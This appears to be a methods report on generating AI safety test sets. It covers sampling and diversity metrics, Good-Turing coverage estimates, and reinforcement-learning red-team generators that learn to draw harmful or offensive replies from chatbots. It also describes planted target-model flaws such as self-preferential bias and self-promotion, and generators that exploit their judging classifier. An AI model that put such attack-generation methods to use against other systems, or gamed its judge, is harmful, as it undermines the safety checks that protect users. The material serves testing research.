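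Altered versions show whether a failure depends on incidental details, but they tell a tester less about the overall failure rate than the same number of separate scenarios. If the results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, and each scenario has m versions, then:

effective number of items = total items / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 50 items consist of five versions of each of ten scenarios, and the correlation between versions of the same scenario is 0.5, the effective number of items is about 17. At a failure rate of 20 percent, the standard error rises from about 6 percentage points to about 10. The same formula applies to batches whose items share a prompt, but the correlation may be smaller or even negative if the generator avoids repeating itself.

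Gupta and colleagues tested how the choice of ideation model affects the scenarios. They asked for 100 political questions per configuration and ran each configuration three times. The choice of model hardly changed the mix of topics, such as the economy or global relations, but it greatly changed the type of question and its political slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions asking for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant.

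Other changes to the prompt had similar effects. Adding two politically charged examples, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions without shifting the topics. Letting the generator search the web and pointing it to the two main US parties' websites made the questions mostly neutral and focused on policy. The main text says that the generator's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but the appendix says that turning reasoning off spread the questions almost perfectly across the political spectrum.

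Examples can also restrict the form of a test. In Bloom's tests for self-preferential bias, the examples showed the target model several options and labeled one as its own. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1 devised another valid test, which asked the target to rank anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's. Adding one example raised the measured bias, but more examples of the same type added little. Testers may therefore prefer to include examples when they want a high failure rate and omit them when they are looking for new kinds of failure.

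The model playing the user can change the failure rate even when the scenarios are identical. Gupta and colleagues gave some target models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for instance by becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. For each oddity, they ran the same 50 scenarios with four models playing the user. With GPT-5 in that role, the abnormally cheerful model scored only about 1 point higher than a normal one on the ten-point scale. With the other three, the difference was about 6 points. A weak simulated user can therefore fail to bring out a behavior that the same scenarios would reveal with a stronger one.

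Varying the reasoning effort of the models running the test also made Bloom's otherwise fairly stable rankings of target models less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between rankings was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort. The comparison covered only four Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration.

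### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee "with their corresponding probabilities". A tester can also ask only for unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 10 percent.

Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, the model gives the best-known joke. If it asks for a list, the model gives several different jokes. If it asks for a distribution, the model gives a set of answers with stated probabilities that resemble how often each answer occurred in its training text.

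The researchers tested the method on creative writing, where it increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They also used it to create training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition math questions with every method, and another model solved them. The researchers then trained three small models on the results and averaged their accuracy on three math benchmarks.

| Request | Poem diversity | Poem quality | Math accuracy |
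|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 61.9 | 30.6% |
| List of answers | 18.3 | 61.2 | 34.3% |
| List with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 36.1% |
| List with probabilities, over several turns | 23.2 | 66.4 | 37.5% |

Without the extra training, the small models averaged 32.8 percent, so training on repetitive questions lowered that average. Comparing the first three rows shows that, for both poems and math, about two thirds of the gain came from asking for a list and the rest came from the probabilities.

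Data that is better for training may not make good test items, because impossible questions do less harm in a training set than in a safety test. One of the nine sample problems printed in the paper asks for something impossible, a line from corner A of a triangle that bisects the angle at corner C.

Two other experiments are closer to safety testing. In one, GPT-4.1 had to write convincing but wrong solutions to school math problems. When asked for one solution at a time, it produced a wrong answer 34 percent of the time. When it reasoned first and then listed several solutions with probabilities, the rate rose to 89 percent. In the other experiment, models played people responding to a persuader who asked them to donate to charity. The distance between the distributions of simulated and real donations, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.39 with ordinary prompts to 0.29 with lists and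 0.20 with the better version of verbalized sampling. A small model trained on real conversations reached 0.12.

Later studies have been less favorable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93 percent of the valid answers, and verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, covered 87 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92 and 94 percent.

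Verbalized sampling can also reduce quality in newer models. In *Creative Priming* (2026), it lowered the judged quality of GPT-5.4's writing from 89.7 to 85.2 and GPT-5 nano's from 90.6 to 83.2. The paper's own method has a separately trained model write starting ideas, which the main model then develops. This gave less variety than verbalized sampling but higher quality than ordinary prompts on all four models tested. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that counted both quality and variety. These results support having testers use a list of starting points and generate several drafts from each.

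### Can the probabilities serve as weights?

If the stated probabilities were accurate, a tester could generate rare scenarios on purpose and use the probabilities to weight the results. Suppose a generator lists four permit problems and gives forged signatures a probability of 5 percent. If the target model fails on half of the forged signatures and on nothing else, the unweighted failure rate is 12.5 percent and the weighted rate is 2.5 percent. But if forged signatures make up only 0.1 percent of real cases, the true rate is 0.05 percent, and the weighted estimate is 50 times too high.

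The best evidence for accuracy comes from a test with US states. Zhang and colleagues asked two models to list all the states with a probability for each, averaged ten attempts, and compared the result with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that treats all states equally. They call this a proof of concept on a simple task.

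Assigning a probability to a permit scenario is much harder than assigning one to a state. If each token of a 200-token scenario has a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 6 in 10^61. A stated probability of 5 percent can therefore at best describe the share of scenarios with the same theme, not that exact text, and the tester has to guess which scenarios the model groups under that theme.

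The numbers models state also tend to be coarse. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found that models' stated confidence is often too high and usually a multiple of 5 percent. If a generator rounded the shares of scenarios the same way, it could not distinguish a theme that occurs once in a hundred cases from one that occurs once in a million. Yet the same review cites a study of public opinion in which the distributions models stated matched real populations better than their token probabilities did, so stated numbers can be useful for common answers.

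Counting repeated answers is an alternative to asking a model for probabilities, but it is not always better. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated for actions with frequencies from repeated samples. The frequencies were better calibrated for GPT-4.1 mini, but the stated probabilities were better calibrated for GPT-5.4 nano.

Different generators would also supply different weights. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models generate distributions of preferences for flights, restaurants and products. The choice of model affected the distributions more than the wording of the prompt did. Each model's distributions were consistent, but they differed between models even on the most likely choices, so stable weights from one generator are not evidence that the weights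 are right.

Training can make models better at following a requested distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models on artificial examples typically reduced their sampling error by a factor of two to four, even for types of distribution that were not in the training examples. Such training would help a generator produce forged signatures in 0.1 percent of items when asked to, but the tester would still have to know that 0.1 percent is the right figure.

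Stated probabilities are a reasonable way to ask for less typical items, but a poor basis for estimating real failure rates. Even if a model perfectly recalled how often each situation occurs in its training text, those frequencies would not match how often the situation comes up in real use. People write about dramatic fraud far more often than about routine paperwork, while a permit office mostly handles paperwork. Users of the method often ignore the probabilities, and *Gacha Decoding* discards them after extracting the answers.

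### Situations missing from the list

A topic list covers only what its author thought of or the generator produced. None of Bloom's configurations produced a significant number of cultural questions, although "cultural" was one of the three types the researchers counted. A target model biased only on cultural questions would have appeared almost unbiased in every set.

Asking for more ideas helps only for a while. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, methods that diversify a small set of answers start to produce repeats over longer runs. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the probability threshold in verbalized sampling increased diversity in creative writing. But on factual questions with a limited set of answers, very low thresholds made results unstable or left the models unable to produce answers, and incorrect answers became more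 common as the threshold fell.

Even a small omission can matter for an estimate of rare failures. If a share u of real cases falls outside the list, then:

real failure rate = (1 − u) × rate on listed cases + u × rate on unlisted cases

Suppose the list covers 99 percent of real cases and the target model fails on one in 10,000 of those. The test does not measure failures in the remaining 1 percent, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to about 1.01 percent. More items on the listed topics would not narrow that range. The tester has to find some of the missing cases, for example in real user requests or incident reports, or by asking people who work in a permit office what has gone wrong.

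## Generators trained to find failures

Besides changing the temperature, filters or prompts, a tester can train the generator itself to write items that the target model fails. In a 2022 DeepMind study, this training made items more than ten times as likely to draw offensive replies, but most of the trained generator's items contained the same word.

### Why reward favors repetition

Testers usually train such a generator by reinforcement learning. When the judge finds the target model's reply to an item unsafe, the training software adjusts the generator's parameters to make that item and similar ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for each unsafe reply and 0 for each safe one, the average reward is the failure rate over the item distribution.

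Training changes the item distribution to maximize the average failure rate. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so a generator gets the most reward by writing only the item with the highest failure probability. If ten items tie for the highest probability, writing one of them gets as much reward as writing all ten. The generator usually ends up writing the one that was most common at the start, because it writes that item more often and so collects more reward for it.

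Several recent studies use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The generator writes a group of items for the same request, and the software compares each item's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes items with a positive advantage more probable and items with a negative advantage less probable. If 2 of 16 items succeed (draw an unsafe reply), those two each have an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces an early success, whatever approach it took. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so nothing discourages repetition even if the items are identical.

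### The penalty for drifting away

To limit this narrowing, testers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The generator then maximizes:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence is the measure used earlier for best-of-n sampling, and the tester chooses β. As in preference training, fully maximizing the objective multiplies each item's starting probability by exp(failure probability / β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

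Suppose an untrained generator of permit scenarios writes mostly about missing inspections. The target model fails 2 percent of those scenarios, 40 percent of scenarios with misleading summaries, and 50 percent of scenarios with forged signatures.

| β | Missing inspection | Misleading summary | Forged signature | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 56.6% | 39.9% | 3.5% | 18.8% |
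| 0.05 | 0.3% | 71.8% | 27.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50.0% |

At a β of 0.01, almost every scenario has a forged signature, although misleading summaries work nearly as well. At 0.2, the scenarios are more varied than before training, because the dominant theme has become less likely and the others more likely.

A high β preserves variety only by keeping the generator close to a model that may rarely find failures. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several values of β with a generator based on GPT-2. At higher values, the tests were more varied but found fewer failures, and no value they tried gave plenty of both.

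### Half a million questions for a chatbot

The approach goes back to the DeepMind study by Perez and colleagues. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which they also used as the generator. They gave the generator a one-line prompt requesting questions to ask someone, and used a smaller classifier to detect offensive replies from the chatbot. Every version of the generator sampled at a top-p of 0.95.

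The untrained generator wrote half a million different questions, and the classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent, as offensive. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, because the classifier was right about only 84.5 percent of messages in a human-labeled test. The researchers then used these questions to produce harder ones by three methods.

The first method left the model unchanged and included five of the questions as examples in each prompt, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. The second fine-tuned the generator on the questions that had drawn such replies, going through them only once to preserve variety. The third started from the fine-tuned generator and applied reinforcement learning, with a weight of α on the KL penalty and 1 − α on the reward.

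To compare the methods, the researchers took 2,598 questions from each, the number available in a set written by people paid to provoke chatbots. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a question shares with others in the same set, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
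| Examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the penalty weight α at 0.4, the trained generator was about as effective as the paid writers and nearly as varied. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled the rate of offensive replies and nearly halved the share of distinct word sequences. Because such a small change in α can affect results this much, a tester can't safely copy a weight from another study and has to try several.

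At 0.3, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most of these asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This generator would need only about 44,000 questions to draw 18,444 offensive replies, but most of those replies would show the same weakness.

The untrained generator's questions were useful in ways that a set about invisibility would not have been. The researchers searched the chatbot's replies to them for text copied from its training data and found 1,709 cases. The questions also revealed failures that the paid writers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in an offensive reply, 37 did not occur in the human dataset.

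Choosing examples by their success reduced variety the least. The researchers drew each example with a probability proportional to exp(score / T), where the score is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. T acts like a temperature, but it affects the choice of examples, not words. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, lowering T from 1 to 0.001 raised the rate of offensive replies from 5.4 to 13.4 percent, while Self-BLEU stayed at about 33.

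However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 7 to 36 percent, so much of the gain may have come from ruder questions. These test how the chatbot handles hostile users more than how it handles polite ones. Reinforcement learning on the larger model also raised the share of offensive questions, but only from 2 percent in the untrained set to about 19 percent.

### The same temperature, less variety

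Newer training methods have the same problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train generators to get harmful answers from GPT-4.1. Before training, a generator with 14 billion parameters succeeded on 23 percent of the harmful requests in a test set, with one message per request. After training, it succeeded on 79 percent, but it had come to frame its requests in only a few ways.

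Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce this loss of variety with a different target model, Phi-4-mini. In each round, Tava trained the generator twice on its successful attacks and then trained the target model to refuse them. After every update, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, always at a temperature of 1.0 and with the same random seeds.

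Tava compared the variety of these attacks with that of the untrained generator's attacks:

attack diversity retention = average distance between attacks now / average distance before training

The distances are between embeddings of attacks on the same request. A value of 1 means the generator has kept all its original spread. In the table, success is the share of requests for which the first attack worked against the original target model.

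| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 4: retention, success | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| Round 8: retention, success | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| Round 12: retention, success | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

All three runs ended with 61 to 63 percent of their original spread, although nobody had changed the temperature. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, but training had changed them. Two generators with the same reported temperature may therefore produce very different amounts of variety.

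Raising the temperature is a poor way to undo the change. In the permit example with β at 0.01, bringing misleading summaries back to 10 percent of scenarios would take a temperature of about 3.2 at the word that decides the theme. The rest of the text would turn to nonsense at a much lower temperature. When Hong and colleagues trained at a temperature of 2.0 instead of 0.7, variety increased but remained far below what they achieved by rewarding novelty directly.

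Stopping training early might help. Two of Tava's runs became more varied at first, with retention reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within the first two updates. By round 4, the generator in run 1 succeeded on 42 percent of requests without losing any spread. But the generator in run 2 still hardly ever succeeded at that point, so the right moment to stop differs even between repetitions of the same experiment.

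A weak penalty may have contributed to the later decline. Tava set β to 0.005. At that setting, fully maximizing the objective would multiply the probability of an item that always succeeds by a factor 7.4 times as large as for an item that succeeds 99 percent of the time. Training for 24 updates stops well short of full maximization but moves in the same direction. The experiment can't show how much the penalty mattered without a run at another β.

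The size of the decline is uncertain. The three runs shared the same 26 requests, and Tava never scored the larger test sets reserved for the end. The attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks were more alike even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.68 to 0.72, a smaller loss.

Stopping early makes the result less certain. Before training, Tava had defined a loss of diversity as retention with its whole 95 percent confidence interval below 0.75 while success rose. None of the six checks at rounds 4 and 8 met this definition. Tava then decided, partly for budget reasons, to end training after round 12. By that time, interim measurements in all three runs had fallen below 0.75. Retention fluctuated widely (in run 1 it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping after low measurements makes the decline look more certain than it is. Some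 decline is still likely, because the final figures were well below 1 and the two earlier studies had found the same pattern.

Two generators with equal retention can also differ in how heavily they rely on one family of strategies, which the retention figures don't show. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven such families. At the last update, one family accounted for 79 percent of the successes in run 1 but only 32 percent in run 3, though both generators had kept a little over 60 percent of their spread.

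### More random words, but few new ideas

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways to keep the generator's word choices random during training. One rewarded randomness whenever the token probabilities became too concentrated. The other rebalanced each update to keep overall randomness steady.

| Training | Success | Average distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.9% | 0.30 |
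| Reward for randomness | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Rebalanced updates | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The reward for randomness produced more varied wording and some new settings, but the attacks still followed a few strategies. Raising the maximum weight of this reward from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent. Rebalancing the updates did not change the dominant strategy. These results fit the earlier distinction between varying an item's wording and varying its idea. The researchers concluded that the reward itself would have to favor new strategies.

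When a generator's attacks lack variety, training a model to resist them can also be less effective. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target model to resist the generator's attacks, and harmful answers on one standard test fell from 18.8 to 4.7 percent. On a collection of attacks in a different style, they fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent. The researchers suggest that the generator's lack of variety may explain the difference.

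### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues added a reward for writing something new. The software compares each item with all those the generator has already written, using shared word sequences and embeddings, and gives a higher reward to items that differ, so a repeated success gets a smaller reward each time. In their tests, this produced more varied items than ordinary reinforcement learning without reducing the number of failures found. When the target models were chatbots, it found more failures, probably because the generator explored more.

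The method's most striking result is less convincing, because a generator that searches widely will also find replies that the classifier wrongly labels toxic. The method found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had given no toxic replies on an earlier test. But in one of the four printed examples, the model merely denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gives that reply a 51 percent chance of being toxic.

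In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified a weakness in comparing each new item with the whole history. Suppose the generator has written 10,000 items and finds one whose average similarity to them is 0.2. If it writes this item 100 more times, the average rises only to about 0.21, so the item still looks new. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each item with only its 16 nearest neighbors, so the average similarity reaches 1 after 16 copies.

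They also turned success into a constraint. Under ordinary training, a reply that the judge scores at 0.96 earns more than one at 0.83, although both are unsafe. DiveR-CT asks only that the average score reach a threshold. While the average is too low, the software gives more weight to success, and once it is high enough, the generator can concentrate on variety. Higher variety scores are better in these results:

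| Training | Success | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL penalty only | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Simply rewarding novelty produced most of the gain in variety of meaning, and the refinements added little. They increased variety of wording more, and they gave testers a threshold that predicts the success rate fairly well. This threshold is useful because Hong and colleagues note that the weight of a novelty reward may need tuning for each model or task.

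Ordinary reinforcement learning, which pursues the highest score, also partly trained its generator to exploit the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues had a second classifier score the same replies, the generator's success rate dropped sharply. DiveR-CT's success rate dropped less, presumably because the method doesn't reward scores above the threshold.

A diversity reward can also make training collapse. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave a generator extra reward for writing attacks unlike those of its untrained version. In one configuration, the generator became more varied and did better on kinds of failure absent from its training, but slightly worse on familiar ones. In another, which used a different target model and judge and three passes over the data instead of one, training collapsed and the generator rarely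 succeeded. The researchers ran each configuration once and always weighted the diversity reward and the original reward equally, so better tuning might prevent the collapse.

Their reward also has a flaw, because it measures each attack's distance only from a fixed set of old attacks, not from the generator's other new ones. A generator that repeated a single attack far from the old set would still earn the full bonus.

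### Fixing the themes in advance

Padmakumar and colleagues also varied the generator's instructions, using 36,220 training prompts that each named a type of failure, a specific example of it and a general approach. Training raised the success rate on familiar types of failure from 34 to 85 percent. Even without a diversity reward, it made the successful attacks only slightly less varied. The researchers did not train a generator on the same failures without the varied prompts, so it is unclear how much the prompts contributed.

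There is good reason to expect them to help, though, because training changes what the generator writes in response to a prompt, but the tester still decides how often to use each prompt. As long as the generator follows its instructions, a theme such as forged signatures keeps its share of the scenarios even if it rarely makes the target model fail. The scenarios within each theme can still become similar, as the attacks on each of Tava's 26 requests did.

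## How to measure what a generated test set covers

A tester who changes the temperature, the filter or the prompts needs a way to tell whether the new items cover more situations than the old ones. Most published comparisons use a diversity score, but a set can be diverse in several ways. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly its items divide among them) and disparity (how much the categories differ). If 80 percent of permit scenarios involve a missing fire inspection and the rest cover forty other problems, the set has high variety but poor balance.

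Even a set that did well on all three could have poor coverage, because diversity depends only on the generated items, while coverage also depends on which situations occur in real use.

### Shared words and average distances

Self-BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences used in the 2022 DeepMind study, averages each item's overlap with all the others. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a scale on which identical items score 1 and completely different ones score 0. The score ignores meaning, so it would be low for "The fire inspection is missing" and "Nobody ever checked the sprinklers", which describe the same problem but have almost no words in common. Self-BLEU also tends to rise as a set grows, because each item has more chances of a match, so testers should compare sets of equal size.

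Measures of wording and measures of meaning can give different results in the same experiment. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled only from tokens labeled valid, the average distance between embeddings, which reflects meaning, was about a fifth larger than with the best top-k setting. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was nearly the same, at 0.69 and 0.71.

The most common embedding score is the average distance between all pairs of items. (The retention figure for trained attackers in the previous section is a ratio of two such averages.) This score can wrongly rank a set with few themes above a set with many. Suppose that one set is split evenly between two themes at a distance of 1.0, and another is split evenly among ten themes at distances of 0.5 from each other. Ignoring differences within themes, the first set has an average distance of 0.50 and the second has 0.45.

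Su and colleagues tested whether 21 embedding measures could correctly order series of five datasets in which only variety, balance or disparity increased. Average pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its correlation with the correct order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia, and the researchers advise against using it. The best measure overall was graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and summarizes the network's structure. Its correlation averaged 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences. One measure they recommend for variety alone is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbor.

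These rankings may not hold for test scenarios. The Wikipedia texts were single sentences, and about 18 percent of a checked sample did not fit their assigned topic. Results also depended on the embedding model. With one model, average pairwise distance tracked balance well but variety badly, while with another it tracked both reasonably well.

### Counting themes

A tester who sorts the items into themes can calculate the effective number of themes, e^H, as in the earlier example of the four workplaces. The Vendi Score applies the same idea without sorting. To calculate it, the tester divides a table of similarities between all pairs of items by the number of items, then takes e to the power of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. Two items count as two if their similarity is 0, as about 1.4 if it is 0.8, and as one if they are identical.

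An effective number measures general repetition well but barely changes when a rare theme is missing. Suppose 800 of 1,000 permit scenarios involve a missing inspection, and the other 200 cover forty problems with five scenarios each. The effective number of themes is 3.45, and removing all five scenarios with forged signatures lowers it only to 3.36. A list of themes with their counts would show the gap at once, provided that the tester had thought to include forged signatures.

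Testers can also ask a language model to rate a set's diversity. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to generate 50 conversations at each of six diversity settings. A judge model that was not told the settings then rated each set from 1 to 10. Its ratings corresponded closely to the settings, which shows that it could distinguish altered copies from separate scenarios. Detecting a missing topic is harder, because the judge has to come up with the topic on its own and may overlook the same topics as the generator.

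### The 2024 audit's two measures

The researchers who audited Anthropic's machine-written questions in 2024 proposed two further embedding measures. One, the *normalized volume ratio*, compares the volume of the smallest box that contains all the embeddings with that of the whole embedding space. The calculation uses logarithms, and the result ranges from 0 (tightly clustered) to 1 (fully spread out). The most extreme items determine the size of the box, so a few outliers can raise the ratio even if all the other items are identical.

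*Embedding diversity entropy* measures how evenly the variation extends in different directions:

embedding diversity entropy = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln d

Here d is the number of dimensions, and each p is the share of the total variance along one direction. The score does not depend on the amount of variation, so halving every distance in a set would not change it.

The auditors compared their new questions, about 180 per category, with equally large samples of the old ones. On average, the volume ratio rose by 2.9 percent and the entropy fell by 1 percent, with mixed results across categories. They suggested that too few variant prompts or too little variety among the examples might explain the declines, but that many of the entropy changes could also be noise. They called the measures a first attempt and said they were not confident that the measures were good.

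Most entropy scores were around 0.65, which is high for a set of 180 items. Such a set can vary in at most 179 directions, so it could not score above 0.75 if the auditors used the same 1,024-dimensional embeddings as elsewhere in the audit.

The scores barely differed, which is surprising because the two pipelines used different generators, temperatures, examples and batch sizes. The old and new questions may have been about equally varied, but the old ones contained stray tags and garbled formatting, which may have raised their scores.

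### How nonsense raises the scores

A garbled item resembles nothing else in the set, so diversity measures tend to count it as variety. This is a particular problem at high temperatures, where many samples in *Intent Factored Generation* contained tokens that aren't from any natural language.

The permit scenarios show the size of the effect. Suppose the distance between two items is 1 if their themes differ and 0 if they match, and each nonsense item counts as its own theme.

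| Set of 1,000 scenarios | Average distance | Effective number of themes |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 themes | 0.36 | 3.45 |
| Without forged signatures | 0.35 | 3.36 |
| A tenth replaced by nonsense | 0.48 | 6.69 |

The nonsense nearly doubles the effective number of themes, while losing a real theme barely changes it. A tester who tuned the temperature to maximize either score would get a worse test.

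Banayeeanzade and colleagues count only valid outputs toward diversity. Testers can likewise remove broken items before computing a score, and report the share they removed. The check should not reject strange but valid items, because the score would then understate what the test set covers.

### Estimating what has not appeared

None of these scores estimates how much is missing from a set. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, does so with a simple count:

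chance that the next item has a new theme ≈ themes seen exactly once / number of items

If 40 themes appear exactly once in 1,000 items, the next item has about a 4 percent chance of introducing a new theme. This is the chance that an item removed at random would have a theme found nowhere in the other 999, since 40 of the 1,000 items are the only example of their theme.

The same counts can help a tester decide whether to generate more items. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses an extension of the method to predict how many new pieces of knowledge further queries to a language model would reveal. For a test set that doubles in size, the predicted number of new themes is roughly the number of themes seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on, with less weight on themes seen more often. If 40 themes were seen once, 15 twice and 5 three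 times, the prediction is about 30 new themes.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, checked the Good-Turing estimate on simulated software with 20 equally common defects. After 25 user reports, the average estimate was 29.3 percent and the true chance of meeting a new defect was 27.7 percent. The estimate was too low in 47 percent of those simulations, so their description of it as a conservative upper bound holds only on average.

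*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that limits the estimate's error for any distribution of themes. For 1,000 items, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent confidence. This is a worst case, and the usual error is much smaller, but proving that the estimate is accurate to within one point would take about 260,000 items.

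A bigger problem for safety testing is that the estimate describes the generator, not the users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make this distinction for software. An estimate based on program-generated test inputs reflects how often the program would produce something new, while one based on user reports reflects what the next user may encounter.

Truncation can therefore reduce the estimate to zero while making coverage worse. The earlier generator sets 10 percent of its scenarios in a prison or one of thirty unusual workplaces, and the rest in a hospital or a bank. In 1,000 items, four or five workplaces will typically appear exactly once, so the estimate is about 0.4 percent. With min-p at 0.1, only the hospital and the bank remain, each appearing hundreds of times, so the estimate is zero. But if real use has the same proportions as the original generator, truncation has raised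 the share of real cases in untested workplaces from about 0.4 percent to 10 percent.

The estimate also assumes that items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If a generator writes 40 items in one reply and avoids repeating itself, more themes will appear exactly once. Training the generator during the test changes the distribution. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, describes a similar bias in tools that use earlier results to choose new inputs, where discoveries can suddenly surge. Garbled items also inflate the estimate. For example, 100 unique ones among 1,000 items would add ten percentage points.

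The estimate of what is missing also depends on how finely the tester divides the themes. If each exact wording is its own theme, nearly every item is unique and the estimate is close to 100 percent. With only two broad themes, it is probably zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can only lower the estimate. They also count categories with too few examples as uncovered, which is useful because one item is rarely enough to test a theme. Even five examples can miss a problem, since a target model that fails on 20 percent of items about forged signatures has a 33 percent chance of handling all five correctly.

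According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a software test has exposed no errors, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input exposes one. An error would be a new discovery, so it cannot be more likely than a new discovery of any kind. This reasoning does not extend to themes in a safety test, because a target model may fail on the 801st scenario about a missing inspection after handling 800 correctly.

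To measure how much of real use a test set covers, a tester needs a sample of real requests. The tester can sort these requests into the same themes as the test items and calculate what share has a matching item. The tester can then apply Good-Turing to the requests to estimate how much of real use the sample missed.

### How much near-duplicates add

In the earlier example of Bloom's altered scenarios, fifty items in ten groups of five gave only as much information as about 17 independent items, because results within a group had a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, a target model that fails on 20 percent of items overall will, after failing one version of a scenario, fail another version 60 percent of the time.

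Adding more versions of the same scenarios soon stops helping, and adding ten new scenarios would help far more. With 100 versions of each of the ten scenarios, the 1,000 items provide only as much information as 19.8 independent items, and adding more versions can't raise this above 20.

The correlation depends on the target model as well as the items, so the same test can be more informative for one model than for another. When Gupta and colleagues ran five versions of each of ten scenarios, scores varied little between versions of a scenario if their average was very high or very low, and much more if it was in between. If a target model always fails on some scenarios and never on others, extra versions of those scenarios add almost no information.

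Versions with the same meaning can have very different failure probabilities, as the reworded harmful requests did. A tester should therefore estimate the correlation from the target model's results, not from how similar the texts are.

### Planting failures and counting how many the test finds

A more direct way to check coverage is to give a target model a known flaw and see whether the test set detects it. For example, a developer could train a model to approve every permit with a forged signature. If 1 in 200 generated items contains a forged signature, a set of 1,000 items has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 in 10,000 does, the chance is about 10 percent.

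A test set's coverage depends partly on whether the generator was told what to look for. Gupta and colleagues planted ten behaviors through hidden instructions and gave Bloom a description of each. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that the scenarios can draw out a behavior the tester names, but it does not show that they would reveal an unexpected one.

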